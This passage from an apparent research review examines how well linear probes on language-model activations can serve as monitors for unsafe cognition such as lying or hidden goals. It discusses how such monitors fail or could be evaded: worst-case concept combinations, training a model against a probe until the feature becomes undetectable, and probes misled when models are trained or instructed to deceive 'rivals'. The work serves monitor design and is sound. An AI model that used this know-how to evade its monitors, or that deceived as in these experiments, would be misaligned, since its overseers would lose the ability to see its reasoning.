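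A more important problem is that the formula is for reading all million concepts correctly on every possible combination of 100, while a monitor may need only one concept. A model could give that concept its own dimension, however crowded the rest are. Even without this, a single probe can do well. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) puts the interference that one probe typically receives at about √(k/d), where k is the number of active concepts and d is the width. For 100 active concepts and 4,096 dimensions, that is about 0.16. Suppose the unsafe concept adds 1 to the score when it is present, the threshold is 0.5, and the interference is roughly normally distributed. The probe then makes the wrong decision only about 0.07% of the time. Across a million concepts, the same error rate would produce almost 700 false detections per activation, alongside the 100 real ones, which is why recovering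 every concept is much harder.

*High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) attributes the k² in the linear formula to the requirement that the readout work on every combination of concepts. At a width of 4,096 with random directions, the worst combination of 100 concepts would shift the score by about 6, while the unsafe concept adds only 1. An ordinary conversation is very unlikely to contain that combination, but someone trying to evade the monitor could look for a combination close to it.

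The estimate of 0.07% also depends on the unsafe concept being as strong as the others. If it adds only 0.3 to the score and the threshold is 0.15, the error rate rises to about 17%. Real concepts don't have random directions either, and those that tend to occur together could consistently raise or lower the score.

### What happens on new combinations

Barin Pacela and colleagues tested several readouts on artificial activations, made by using a random matrix to combine up to 10,000 known concepts. The task was again to detect whether the strength of concept 1 was above 0.5. In the smallest version, the fitting data contained the pairs 1-2 and 2-3, and the test data contained the pair 1-3. In the larger versions, concept 1 occurred only with concepts from the first half of the list during fitting, and only with concepts from the second half during testing.

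This test is demanding partly because of superposition and partly because concepts from the second half appeared in the fitting data only without concept 1. A probe could therefore learn to treat them as evidence against concept 1, which is the same aliasing problem as before.

Besides linear probes, they tested two kinds of nonlinear readout. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active features at a time. Its decoder holds a dictionary, which is a list of directions, one for each feature. Its encoder calculates in a single pass how strongly each feature is present. Sparse coding also uses a dictionary but has no encoder. For each activation y, it searches for the strengths h that minimise

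½‖y − Wh‖² + λ Σ|hᵢ|

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the activation, and the second pushes most strengths to zero. The search starts with all strengths at zero and typically takes 100 to 300 steps. For both methods, Barin Pacela and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression on the recovered strengths.

Sparse coding with the true dictionary was about 97% accurate on the new combinations, even with 10,000 concepts, so the activations still contained the necessary information. In practice nobody knows the true dictionary, so sparse coding that has to learn one is a fairer comparison. With up to 500 concepts, it reached 92% accuracy, compared with 83% for the linear probe. In a separate test with 100 concepts, ten of them active, and 47 dimensions, it reached 88% once it had at least 1,000 examples, compared with 68% for the linear probe. The SAEs did worse than the linear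 probe in that test, however much data they had. With many thousands of concepts, sparse coding could no longer learn a good dictionary and also did worse than the linear probe.

Barin Pacela and colleagues conclude that linear probes are inadequate under superposition. Part of their evidence is the average correlation between the recovered and true strengths of all the concepts, which fell to 0.07 for linear readouts at 10,000 concepts. But the linear probe's AUROC for concept 1 on the new combinations stayed at about 0.93. In another experiment, with 1,000 concepts, the AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.88 as more concepts were active at once. A monitor for one concept has to detect that concept rather than recover all of them, and the linear probe mostly did so, although its ranking held up better than its accuracy at a fixed threshold.

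### Encoder or dictionary

The published accounts of this experiment disagree about why SAEs fail. In the August 2026 conference proceedings, Barin Pacela and colleagues blame the fixed encoder in their abstract. They write that its error "dominates all other error sources" and that searching for the strengths separately for each activation helps substantially, even with an SAE's dictionary. In the preprint's abstract, they blame the dictionary and say that replacing the encoder does not close the gap. The preprint is the later of the two, since a footnote in it describes it as a slightly updated version of the published manuscript. Its corrigendum doesn't explain the disagreement, because it covers only the presentation of one table and states that the claims are unchanged. The entry for *Stop Probing, Start Coding* on the website of ICML, another conference, also gives the dictionary as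 the cause.

There are good theoretical reasons to suspect the encoder. In a common type of SAE, the encoder computes each feature as a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates and sets negative values to zero. An alarm based on one feature therefore has a flat boundary, like a linear probe's. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves that the linear bound still applies after adding a constant and an activation function of this kind. In the example with three concepts, the correct rule has to compare two sums, y₁ and y₁ − y₂, which a single feature cannot do. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2025) had already proved that an SAE's encoder is too simple to recover sparse features accurately, even when accurate recovery is possible.

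The experiments in the preprint, however, suggest that the main problem is the dictionary. Barin Pacela and colleagues kept each SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with the step-by-step search. The average correlation with the true concepts stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4, while sparse coding that learned its own dictionary reached 0.75 to 0.95. The directions in most SAE dictionaries were far from the true ones. The exception was an SAE that keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features, which learned good directions with 100 concepts but lost that advantage with 5,000.

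The encoder still matters, and it is still described as the bottleneck in parts of the preprint's appendix. With 5,000 concepts and a better choice of λ, replacing the encoder raised the correlation from about 0.25 to 0.4 for some SAEs. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) also found that, with a fixed dictionary, recalculating the strengths for each example improves them. Most plausibly, both the encoder and the dictionary fail, and a better encoder can't make up for a dictionary with the wrong directions.

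Other experiments with artificial data confirm that SAEs often learn poor dictionaries. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested several types of SAE that explained around 70% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the true features. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 SAEs on data in which some features tended to occur together. None recovered the full dictionary, even though they rebuilt the activations almost perfectly. A developer therefore can't judge an SAE's features by how well it rebuilds activations.

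Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic. They trained SAEs of different sizes on two large text-embedding models and found that about 70% of the features in the SAEs with roughly 4,000 features had matches in every larger SAE. This suggests that many features reflect something stable in the model, though two SAEs could also agree on a wrong direction. Peng and colleagues note that no method of this kind can separate two features that always occur together. A monitor could therefore merge a harmless feature with an unsafe one.

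### Results on real language models

Barin Pacela and colleagues also compared the readouts on two real models, using eight text-classification datasets with tasks such as identifying a person's occupation from a biography. Average test accuracy was:

| Model | Linear probe on activations | Probe on SAE features | Probe on sparse-coding features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 92.21% | 92.21% | 92.38% |
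| Gemma-2-2B | 95.62% | 94.63% | 95.79% |

Sparse coding beat the linear probe by 0.17 percentage points on both models. On Pythia-70M, where each dataset had 1,000 test examples, that is about 14 more correct answers out of 8,000. On Gemma-2-2B, sparse coding beat the SAE on all eight datasets but beat the linear probe on only six. The SAEs did not beat the linear probe, which agrees with what Kantamneni and colleagues reported in 2025. At least for Pythia-70M, this may be weak evidence about well-trained SAEs, because the SAE had 2,048 features and was trained on only 50,000 tokens.

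These results don't test the main argument, because the test texts came from the same sources as the fitting texts. Barin Pacela and colleagues point out that no public natural-language benchmark holds out particular combinations of concepts. Their evidence that linear probes fail on new combinations therefore comes entirely from artificial activations, in which each concept is stored linearly along a random direction.

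## Curved features and stored combinations found inside models

Researchers have found features in trained models that no single direction captures, and a linear probe misses some of them completely. They have also found directions for combinations of features, including XORs. A linear probe can read these combinations even though it could not have computed them from the separate features.

### Othello and the choice of labels

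Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello. It learned to predict legal moves, although its training included no description of the rules or the board. To test whether it represented the state of the board, they fitted a probe for each of the 64 squares to classify that square as black, white or empty. Linear probes classified the squares poorly, but probes that were small neural networks did well.

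Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled each stone as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, and linear probes then worked. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), the accuracy of linear probes with these labels rises from 90.8% at the first layer to 99.5% at the sixth.

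A stone is black if it is black's turn and the stone belongs to the player about to move, or if it is white's turn and the stone belongs to the opponent. Colour is therefore the XOR of ownership and turn, apart from a change of sign. Reading colour from the ownership direction gives the correct answer for every stone on black's turns and the wrong answer for every stone on white's turns.

The linear probes for colour were still 62 to 75% accurate, but empty squares could explain most of that. Othello starts with four stones and each move adds one, so over a 60-move game about 46% of the squares are empty on average. A probe that classified every empty square correctly and assigned colours to the occupied squares at random would be right about 73% of the time.

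The rules treat both players alike, so the model needs only ownership to work out which moves are legal. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg also controlled the model's behaviour by adding and subtracting ownership directions, which is evidence that the model uses them. The earlier linear probes had failed because of their labels, even though the model represented the board linearly. A monitor for unsafe cognition could have the same problem. Suppose a model tracks whether a claim contradicts what the user believes, and whether the user is right. If a developer labels claims as true or false, the probe has to compute an XOR of two features that might each be linear. Better labels would help more than a more flexible probe, but the developer would have to guess what the model tracks.

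Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, went back to the Othello model to see how its directions are related. Plain linear probes need 192 of them, one for each combination of a square and a label (own stone, opponent's stone or empty). The tensor product probe learns a vector r for each square, a vector f for each label, and a linear map M that turns the activation h into a matrix. Its score for a square and a label is

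s = rᵀ M(h) f

The formula multiplies the square's vector by the label's vector, but the activation appears only once, so for any given square and label the score is still a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates. The probe matched the 99% accuracy of plain linear probes with 58% as many parameters. When Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg compressed the linear probes to the same size by a generic method, accuracy fell to 85%. The learned vectors also partly reproduced the layout of the board. About 60% of the squares whose vectors were most similar to a given square's vector were next to that square.

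The 192 directions clearly have a shared structure, though Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg do not claim that the model stores the board in this factored form. A linear monitor would lose nothing here, because each combination of two concepts, such as "this square holds an opponent's stone", has its own direction.

### Circles

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues studied how language models represent days and months. They gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B short problems such as "Two days from Monday is". In both models, the activations for the starting day formed a circle in the two directions along which they varied most. GPT-2 also has circles but does no better than a trivial method on these problems, so a circle does not prove that a model can do the arithmetic.

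A linear probe can detect any particular day of the week, even though no single direction captures the day of the week. If the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1 and projected onto the direction of Monday, Monday scores 1, Sunday and Tuesday score 0.62, and the others score less. A threshold of 0.8 therefore picks out Monday. A probe can detect weekends just as easily, because Saturday and Sunday both score 0.90 along the direction halfway between them, while Friday and Monday score 0.22. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) likewise describes these circular features as linearly readable.

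A linear probe fails on some groups of days. A straight line cuts a circle into two arcs, so no weighted sum of the two coordinates can flag Tuesday and Friday without also flagging either Wednesday and Thursday or Saturday through Monday. The probe would need another direction that separates Tuesday and Friday from the other days.

It is disputed whether the weekdays form a continuous circle. Activations from ordinary text can appear to lie between two weekdays, perhaps because the model moves smoothly around the circle, or perhaps because the surrounding text shifts all seven days by the same amount. To separate these explanations, *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) takes 32,799 excerpts from web text that end in a weekday, replaces that weekday with each of the seven in turn, and subtracts the average of the seven activations. Its title suggests separate spokes rather than a continuous ring.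 That would suit linear probes, because each day would have its own direction.

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg list other reported shapes, including a circle for emotions and a helix for numbers. In a small transformer trained on multiplication, the ten digits sit at the corners of a pentagonal prism. A flat boundary can separate any one corner of the prism from the rest, so a linear probe can detect each digit.

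### A feature that depends on distance

A 2026 puzzle from BlueDot, an organisation that teaches AI safety, contains a feature that linear probes miss. The puzzle is a small classifier that detects eight properties of short texts, such as whether they mention a food, a colour or a country. In one hidden layer with 64 dimensions, linear probes detect seven of the properties with AUROCs of at least 0.995. For mentions of a country, a linear probe has an AUROC of 0.487, which is no better than guessing. The layer's activations do contain information about whether a text mentions a country, because a small neural network fitted to them reaches 0.987.

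In a published solution, the solver first tested whether "country" is a combination of two of the other seven properties, trying XOR, AND and OR on each of the 21 pairs. None of the 63 combinations agreed with the country label more than 51.2% of the time. The solver then fitted a second-order probe to the eight directions along which the activations varied most, and this probe reached 0.973.

Nearly all of that came from the square of one projection, onto a direction close to the one for food. The sign of the projection on the food direction shows whether the text mentions a food. Texts that mention a country have projections near zero, while other texts lie further out on both sides. The squared food projection alone detects country mentions with an AUROC of 0.976, even though food and country are statistically independent in the texts.

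This is a curved main effect, like the earlier example of a monitor that has to flag both extremes of confidence. It involves no interaction between the food direction and any other direction. A probe that fitted a separate flexible curve to each of the 64 coordinates could still miss it, because the food direction is a weighted sum of many coordinates, and squaring that sum produces terms that multiply different coordinates together.

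One puzzle model can't show how often this happens in language models, but the solver's next experiment suggests a way to cause it. The solver trained a linear probe to detect countries from two hidden coordinates of a similar classifier, and trained the rest of the network to defeat the probe. The final linear probe had an AUROC of 0.519 and a small neural network had 0.974, while the classifier itself still identified countries with about 95% accuracy. Texts that mentioned a country had split into two clusters with the other texts between them, an arrangement nobody had specified. A developer who trains a model until its linear monitor stops flagging it would create similar pressure, and the model could keep the unsafe feature in a form that the monitor can't detect.

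### How far this applies to safety features

The cases involving the colour of a stone, the day of the week and the mention of a country show that networks can store information in curved forms. They are weak evidence about how a model stores deception or a hidden goal, because none of them is a safety feature. The reported circle for emotions is somewhat more relevant, since a monitor might look for hostility.

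Hewitt's experiments use steering, a more typical way to control language models, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Hewitt found a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, including writing with negative sentiment, depending on how strongly it is added. If features were directions whose length gives their intensity, adding more of the vector would produce more of the same behaviour. In another experiment, two vectors each steered towards one task, but their sum steered towards an unrelated third task. The effect of one vector therefore depended on whether the other was present, which means the two interacted in the model's later processing.

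A linear probe along Hewitt's first vector would give a score that rises steadily with the amount added, so no threshold could single out a task that appears only at the second of the four strengths. However, Hewitt optimised these vectors to have this effect, so a model's activations might never contain them in ordinary use. Hewitt anticipates this objection and replies that the usual steering vectors, such as differences between average activations, are no more natural. That is a fair point about steering, but a monitor has to work on the activations that occur in practice, and vectors found by optimisation provide little evidence about those.

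### XORs in LLaMA-2-13B

In 2024, a researcher suggested that a language model that stores two features linearly also tends to store their XOR linearly, even when the XOR has no obvious use. Another researcher thought the claim was absurd and ran experiments to refute it, but the results confirmed it.

The experiments used LLaMA-2-13B, a language model from Meta whose activations have 5,120 coordinates. The texts were statements such as "The city of Bangkok is in Thailand" and their negations. Half began with "Alice:" and the rest with "Bob:". Each statement had three features: whether it began with "Alice", whether it contained "not", and whether it was true. The researcher saved the layer 14 activation at the final full stop, fitted linear probes to 80% of the statements and tested them on the rest.

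Linear probes for the XORs had perfect or nearly perfect accuracy. One of them detected statements containing exactly one of the words "Alice" and "not", a property that seems useless for predicting text. A linear probe can get 75% accuracy on any balanced XOR by detecting the OR, which is wrong only when both features are true, but much higher accuracy requires information about the combination itself.

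As a check, the researcher took the average activation of the negated statements and subtracted it from each negated statement's activation, then did the same for the statements without negation. After this, no linear probe could detect "not", but linear probes could still detect the XOR of "not" with each of the other two features.

As a second check, the researcher shuffled the numbers within each of the model's weight matrices. "Alice" and "not" remained readable in the scrambled model because each word still had the same starting vector every time it appeared, but the XOR probe no longer beat 75% accuracy. This suggests that the XORs come from something the model learned, rather than from having thousands of coordinates. However, another researcher complicated that conclusion by simulating artificial features passing through random networks. Their XORs became readable when the inputs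 contained many copies of each feature.

The dataset was also small, with about 3,000 statements for 5,120 coordinates. Randomly splitting it made the fitting and test sets dependent, because a word that happened to occur in more true statements in one set had to occur in more false statements in the other. As a result, some scores for the scrambled model were below 50%. This dependence makes the scrambled-model check less reliable, but it cannot easily explain the original model's near-perfect accuracy.

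Attempts to find stored XORs elsewhere gave mixed results. One researcher tested a different model on Amazon reviews, with "Alice" or "Bob" in front of each. Probes for the name and for the sentiment were both over 90% accurate, but the researcher reported, with low confidence, that the XOR probe reached at most 75%, which is the accuracy it would get by detecting only the OR. In the much smaller Pythia-70M, an XOR probe beat 75% only at the last layer and only at one point in training. There is good evidence that LLaMA-2-13B stores some XORs on short, uniform statements, but much weaker evidence that language models do so in general.

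No model could store every XOR of its features if XORs of three or more features are included. A theorem by Forster implies that making all XORs of n features linearly readable takes roughly 2^(n/2) dimensions when every combination of the features can occur. For 25 features that is about 5,800 dimensions, more than LLaMA-2-13B has. XORs of pairs need far fewer dimensions, since 25 features form only 300 pairs.

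### Where an XOR direction could come from

A model doesn't have to compute an XOR in order to store one. Code two features a and b as −1 or +1, and suppose that all four combinations are equally common. Apart from noise, the average activation for each combination is then

z = m + a·u + b·v + ab·r

where m is the overall average, u and v are the vectors for the two main effects, and r is the vector for the interaction. In this coding, the XOR is −ab. A linear probe can therefore read it whenever r points at least partly outside the plane of u and v.

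Many computations would produce such a vector. A model might have a feature for Michael Jordan, which is present when the first name is Michael and the last name is Jordan. If true is 1 and false is 0, then

a XOR b = a + b − 2(a AND b)

so a probe that can read both names and the feature for their combination can also read the XOR. Another suggestion from the 2024 discussion was interference. Some of the components that write a into the activation also help to write b, and might write a slightly differently when b is present. Any consistent difference adds to r.

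Some XORs could also be useful. The word "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence, and the model may handle this by combining "not" with other features. Early layers might even compute many combinations in advance, before the model has computed which ones later layers will need. If XORs come from interference, there should be many weak XOR directions, while an XOR that the model relies on could be as strong as any other feature.

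### How a probe learns the wrong direction

An XOR direction can mislead a probe built to detect a different feature. Suppose a developer wants to detect a, but b is −1 in all the fitting data. The XOR then changes whenever a does, which is another case of aliasing, and each change moves the activation along u − r.

A difference-of-means probe makes the effect easy to calculate. Its weights are the average activation of the positive examples minus the average activation of the negative ones. Let u have length 1 and r have length s, and let u, v and r be at right angles. The probe's weights are then proportional to u − r. Leaving out constants, its scores are

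when b = −1: a(u − r)·(u − r) = a(1 + s²)

when b = +1: a(u + r)·(u − r) = a(1 − s²)

If the XOR direction is as strong as the direction for a, then s = 1 and the margin falls from 2 to 0 when b changes, so a probe that is perfect on its fitting data becomes useless on the new data. The researcher who ran the LLaMA experiments pointed out that this would be strange. A sentiment probe fitted on film reviews would fail completely on product reviews, because any feature that separates the two kinds of review could be b. In practice, probes often transfer reasonably well, and do worse as the new data become less similar to the old.

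The usual reply is that XOR directions are less salient, meaning that activations vary less along them. At s = 0.5, the margin falls from 1.25 to 0.75, but the probe still classifies every case correctly when there is no noise. The LLaMA activations fit this explanation because "not" and "Alice" appeared along the first and third directions of greatest variation, while their XOR became visible only from the sixth onwards.

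The researcher who first suggested that models store XORs also gave reasons to expect low salience. Training should devote more of a model's capacity to features that are useful for prediction, and XORs that arise by accident should become weaker as they combine more features. The researcher also thought the problem wasn't new, since it is a spurious correlation between a and the XOR in the fitting data. The experimenter agreed but thought it was harder to fix, because developers cannot control for every combination of features. For a single pair, varying b independently of a is enough, since r then contributes nothing to the difference of means, but it is hard to know which features to vary.

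Weak XOR directions can also add up. Suppose that n features are constant in the fitting data, that each has its own XOR direction with a, and that all these directions have strength s and are at right angles. If k of the n features change in use, the margin is

1 + (n − 2k)s²

With n = 100 and s = 0.1, the margin is 2 on the fitting data, 1 if half the features change, and 0 if all change. This gradual decline looks more like what researchers see in practice than the sudden failure at s = 1.

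In the LLaMA experiments, a truth probe fitted on statements that began with "Alice" also worked on those that began with "Bob", but a probe fitted on statements without "not" did much worse on negated ones. The difference makes sense if models store more useful XORs more strongly. The XOR of truth with "Alice" has no natural meaning, but the XOR of truth with "not" indicates whether the city is in the named country. A model needs that fact to judge either version of the statement, so it may well store it strongly. In statements without "not", the statement is true exactly when the city is in the named country, so a probe fitted on them can't separate the two.

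### Neurons that combine features

Researchers have to search for the directions of most features, but a model's neurons are already separate units. Neurons are the hidden units of the MLP, the block in each transformer layer that processes each token's vector separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that a neuron adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by how strongly the neuron is active. A neuron that responds only to a particular combination of features therefore gives that combination a direction.

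Neurons are also a more natural choice of variables for counting interactions than the coordinates of the residual stream, because the MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately. For years this was of limited use, since many neurons appeared to respond to several unrelated things. An interaction between two such neurons would have been almost impossible to interpret.

Several studies from 2026 challenge that view. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) looked separately at the positive and negative activations of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of them have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the essay a working hypothesis. The percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and on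 what counts as one job. For example, one neuron first responded to "iy", then to "diy" and finally to "do it yourself", which could count as one job or three.

Shone and Dunlap, at Anthropic, studied what neurons add to the model's output as well as what activates them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* reports that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates on what looks like an odd mixture of text, but it promotes the word "John" both in text about a password cracker called John the Ripper and when the text calls for the name of the fourth Gospel's author.

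Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as SAE features do. Another study tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which selects blocks of neurons, called experts, for each token. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in these experts, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

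If most neurons have one job, a researcher could describe an interaction between two neurons in words. Sparsity also reduces the number of pairs to check. The experts chosen for a token contain 4,096 neurons per layer, which form about 8.4 million pairs, while the strongest 320 form about 51,000. Those 320 differ from token to token, so the list for a whole dataset would be much longer. Larger models may also be harder to analyse. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models and found that bigger ones need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number of neurons needed per token rose about twentyfold.

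A model with clean neurons can still have many interactions between concepts. In many current models, a neuron's activation is the product of two quantities, each computed from a different weighted sum of the residual stream, so a single neuron can compute something close to an AND. If a neuron detects only the combination of a method for causing harm and an intent to use it, that combination is an interaction between two concepts but a main effect of one neuron. Counting interactions between neurons would miss it, so a low count could just mean that individual neurons already combine the concepts.

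A minority of neurons have several roles. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that occasionally plays a part in text about tornadoes, and they find that such a neuron works with different parts of the network in each role. A linear probe on neuron activations gives the neuron the same weight in either role. Telling the roles apart would take information from other neurons, so if the label depended on the role, a probe might need an interaction term between neurons.

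Most linear monitors use the residual stream, where overlapping directions may still be a problem even if MLP neurons are free of superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, arguing that the residual stream needs compression much more and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. A monitor could use neurons directly, but that has not yet proved better. In Shone and Dunlap's tests, neurons selected without labelled data usually detected harmful text better than keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

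### The same direction helps and misleads

An XOR direction can let a probe detect lies, but it can also cause a probe to learn the wrong thing. In the earlier example of a model that affirms or denies claims, a stands for a false claim, b for a denial, and a lie is their XOR. Suppose the activations contain a, b and their XOR as in the calculation above, plus random noise with standard deviation 0.5 in every direction. The table compares two difference-of-means probes, one fitted only on affirmations and the other on all four combinations in equal numbers.

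| Strength of XOR direction, s | Fitted on affirmations: accuracy on affirmations | Same probe: detecting false claims among denials | Same probe: detecting lies among denials | Fitted on all four combinations: detecting lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 2.3% | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 98.7% | 91.0% | 9.0% | 84.1% |
| 0.8 | 99.5% | 71.3% | 28.7% | 94.5% |
| 1 | 99.8% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 97.7% |
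| 1.2 | 99.9% | 28.7% | 71.3% | 99.2% |

With balanced data, the lie detector steadily improves as the XOR direction gets stronger. With affirmations alone, the effect depends on what the developer wants to detect. If the target is false claims, the salience reply is reassuring, because a weak XOR direction does little damage. But low salience is a problem if the target is lies, because at s = 0.5 the probe fitted on affirmations has mostly learned to detect false claims and gets 91% of the denials wrong.

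A developer can't detect the failure in either case from accuracy on affirmations, which rises with s because the XOR direction provides a second copy of the same signal. Comparing layers by accuracy on held-out affirmations would favour the layer with the strongest XOR direction, which is the worst one for detecting false claims among denials.

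## Experiments in which the hidden fact is planted

To test whether real probes learn the wrong feature in this way, researchers need to know in advance what information the model has. They can put a fact in the model's prompt and get the model to lie about it, or train a hidden goal into the model and then ask about it.

### A secret bit, an ally and a rival

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a simple game. In each round, the system prompt gives the model a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the flag's value. A model that plays well gives an ally the true value and a rival the opposite one.

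The model has to answer with a single letter, using a code that changes every round, such as L for 0 and K for 1. Without the code, a probe could succeed just by detecting which digit the model is about to write. Each round has four labels:

| Label | Meaning | Ally asks, bit is 1 | Rival asks, bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | The secret bit | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | The value that good play requires | 1 | 0 |
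| Letter | The code letter for the prescribed answer | K | L |
| Actual answer | The value the model gives, once decoded | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |

Jayabahu tested two kinds of deceptive model. The reward-trained models learned the game by reinforcement learning, gaining 1.5 points for a false answer to a rival and losing 2 for a truthful one. Instead of this training, the instructed models had a system prompt telling them to deceive rivals. The probes were logistic regressions, one per layer, fitted on the activation just before the model wrote its letter.

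### Why an ally-fitted probe is not a truth probe

The truth matches the prescribed answer when the user is an ally and differs from it when the user is a rival, so

truth = prescribed answer XOR user is a rival

The prompt states the truth and the user's role, and the model has to compute the prescribed answer, so the activations may well contain all three. If they contained only the prescribed answer and the role, along two directions, no linear probe could recover the truth.

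On ally trials, the truth and the prescribed answer always match. If a developer fits a probe on those trials alone, it would get the same weights whichever of the two it was meant to detect, so the ally data give no reason to call it a truth probe rather than a probe for the prescribed answer.

On rival trials the two labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for the truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer add up to 1. An AUROC near zero for the truth is therefore not evidence that the model has hidden or forgotten the truth.

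### Fitting on both kinds of trial

Adding rival trials to the fitting data separates the two labels. The table gives the AUROC of each probe at the model's final layer for detecting the truth on new rival trials.

| Model | False answers to rivals | Fitted on ally trials | Fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, reward-trained (average of three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
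| Qwen2.5-14B, reward-trained | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained, same answer to every rival | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, reward-trained, same answer to every rival | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

Every probe in the table is linear. The truth is an XOR of the prescribed answer and the role, so a weighted sum of those two features cannot compute it. Linear probes could still recover the truth once the data separated the labels, because the model represented it along a separate direction.

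The ally-fitted probe probably learned a mixture of the truth and the prescribed answer. The margin calculation for XOR directions applies here. If the prescribed-answer direction is s times as strong as the truth direction and perpendicular to it, a difference-of-means probe fitted on ally trials has a margin of 1 − s² on rival trials, so it ranks them backwards when s is above 1. Under the same assumptions, the cosine between the ally-fitted and mixed-fitted directions should be 1/√(1 + s²). Jayabahu measured cosines of 0.53 to 0.59 in four reward-trained models, which correspond to s between about 1.4 and 1.6, so the formula correctly predicts a reversed ranking. This is only a rough check, since the real probes were logistic regressions and the real directions may not be perpendicular.

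The choice of layer matters for the same reason. In the first Gemma run, the ally-fitted probe still worked in the middle layers, but it fell to 0.354 at layer 26 of 42 and to 0.000 from layer 29 onwards. The mixed-fitted probe was perfect from layer 4 to the end. Later layers prepare the answer, which would explain why the prescribed answer dominates there.

The last two models in the table did not invert. The Llama model told every rival that the bit was 1, and the Mistral model told every rival that it was 0. Each was wrong about half the time by chance, so its overall lying rate looks like that of a model halfway through learning to deceive. The prescribed answer was still the opposite of the truth in these trials, so the labels alone don't explain why the probes kept working. Perhaps these two models never computed the prescribed answer for rivals, so there was no strong direction representing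 it that could mislead the probe.

Probes do not reliably get worse as the lying rate rises, either. In three training runs of Llama-3.1-8B on a version of the game without the letter code, the ally-fitted probe kept an AUROC of 1.000 until at least 90% of the answers to rivals were false. The AUROC then dropped to nearly zero, in one run over a range of about six percentage points in the lying rate.

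The mixed-fitting result has two main limitations. The mixed-fitted probes had 700 examples and the ally-fitted ones about 350, and Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers. Extra ally trials could not have separated the labels, but some of the improvement may come from more data. Mixed fitting also requires labelled lies, which a developer won't have if nobody has caught the model lying.

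The more serious limitation is that the prompt states the bit, so the probe may only be detecting a copy of the input rather than what the model believes. The result also does not show that the model uses this direction. When Jayabahu added the mixed-fitted direction to the activations of the reward-trained Gemma model, at most 2 in 1,000 answers to rivals became truthful.

### A bit the model has to work out

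A second version of the game deals with part of this problem. The prompt might state that queue P holds 74 items, that queue Q holds 21, and that the bit is 1 if P holds fewer than Q. The bit is then 0, but the prompt never states this. Half of the rules use "more" instead of "fewer", so the bit is the XOR of which queue is longer and which of the two words the rule uses.

In an instructed Gemma-2-9B, linear probes detected both facts perfectly at layers 8 and 16. At those layers, a probe for the bit, fitted on ally and rival trials together, had AUROCs of only 0.442 and 0.530. Its AUROC reached 1.000 by about layer 24.

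A weighted sum therefore could not combine the two facts in the earlier layers, but by the later layers the model had compared them itself and stored the result.

Jayabahu also fitted probes on prompts in which the rule was always "more", so the bit depended only on which queue was longer. At layers 16 and 20, these probes had an AUROC of 0.000 when the rule was reversed. At layer 28, probes fitted on the same prompts reached 0.939. The data had the same defect at every layer, but it did much less harm at layer 28, by which point the model had computed the answer.

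The probes also transferred to new wordings of the problem. When Jayabahu fitted a probe on two of the four templates and applied it unchanged to the other two, it reached 0.984 at layer 28.

No model in this version of the game deceived reliably. In one Gemma run, the model gave rivals a false answer only 54.5% of the time and gave allies the right one 73.3% of the time. Three attempts to train a model by reinforcement learning to lie about an inferred bit failed. The near-zero AUROCs therefore come only from models that were given the bit in their prompts.

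### Refitting a probe can create a difference

Researchers often compare prompts or training stages by fitting a new probe for each one. Jayabahu did this for 14 wordings of the instruction to deceive rivals, using the same Llama-3.1-8B model throughout. The probes' AUROCs on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. This spread makes it look as if some wordings led the model to hide the truth.

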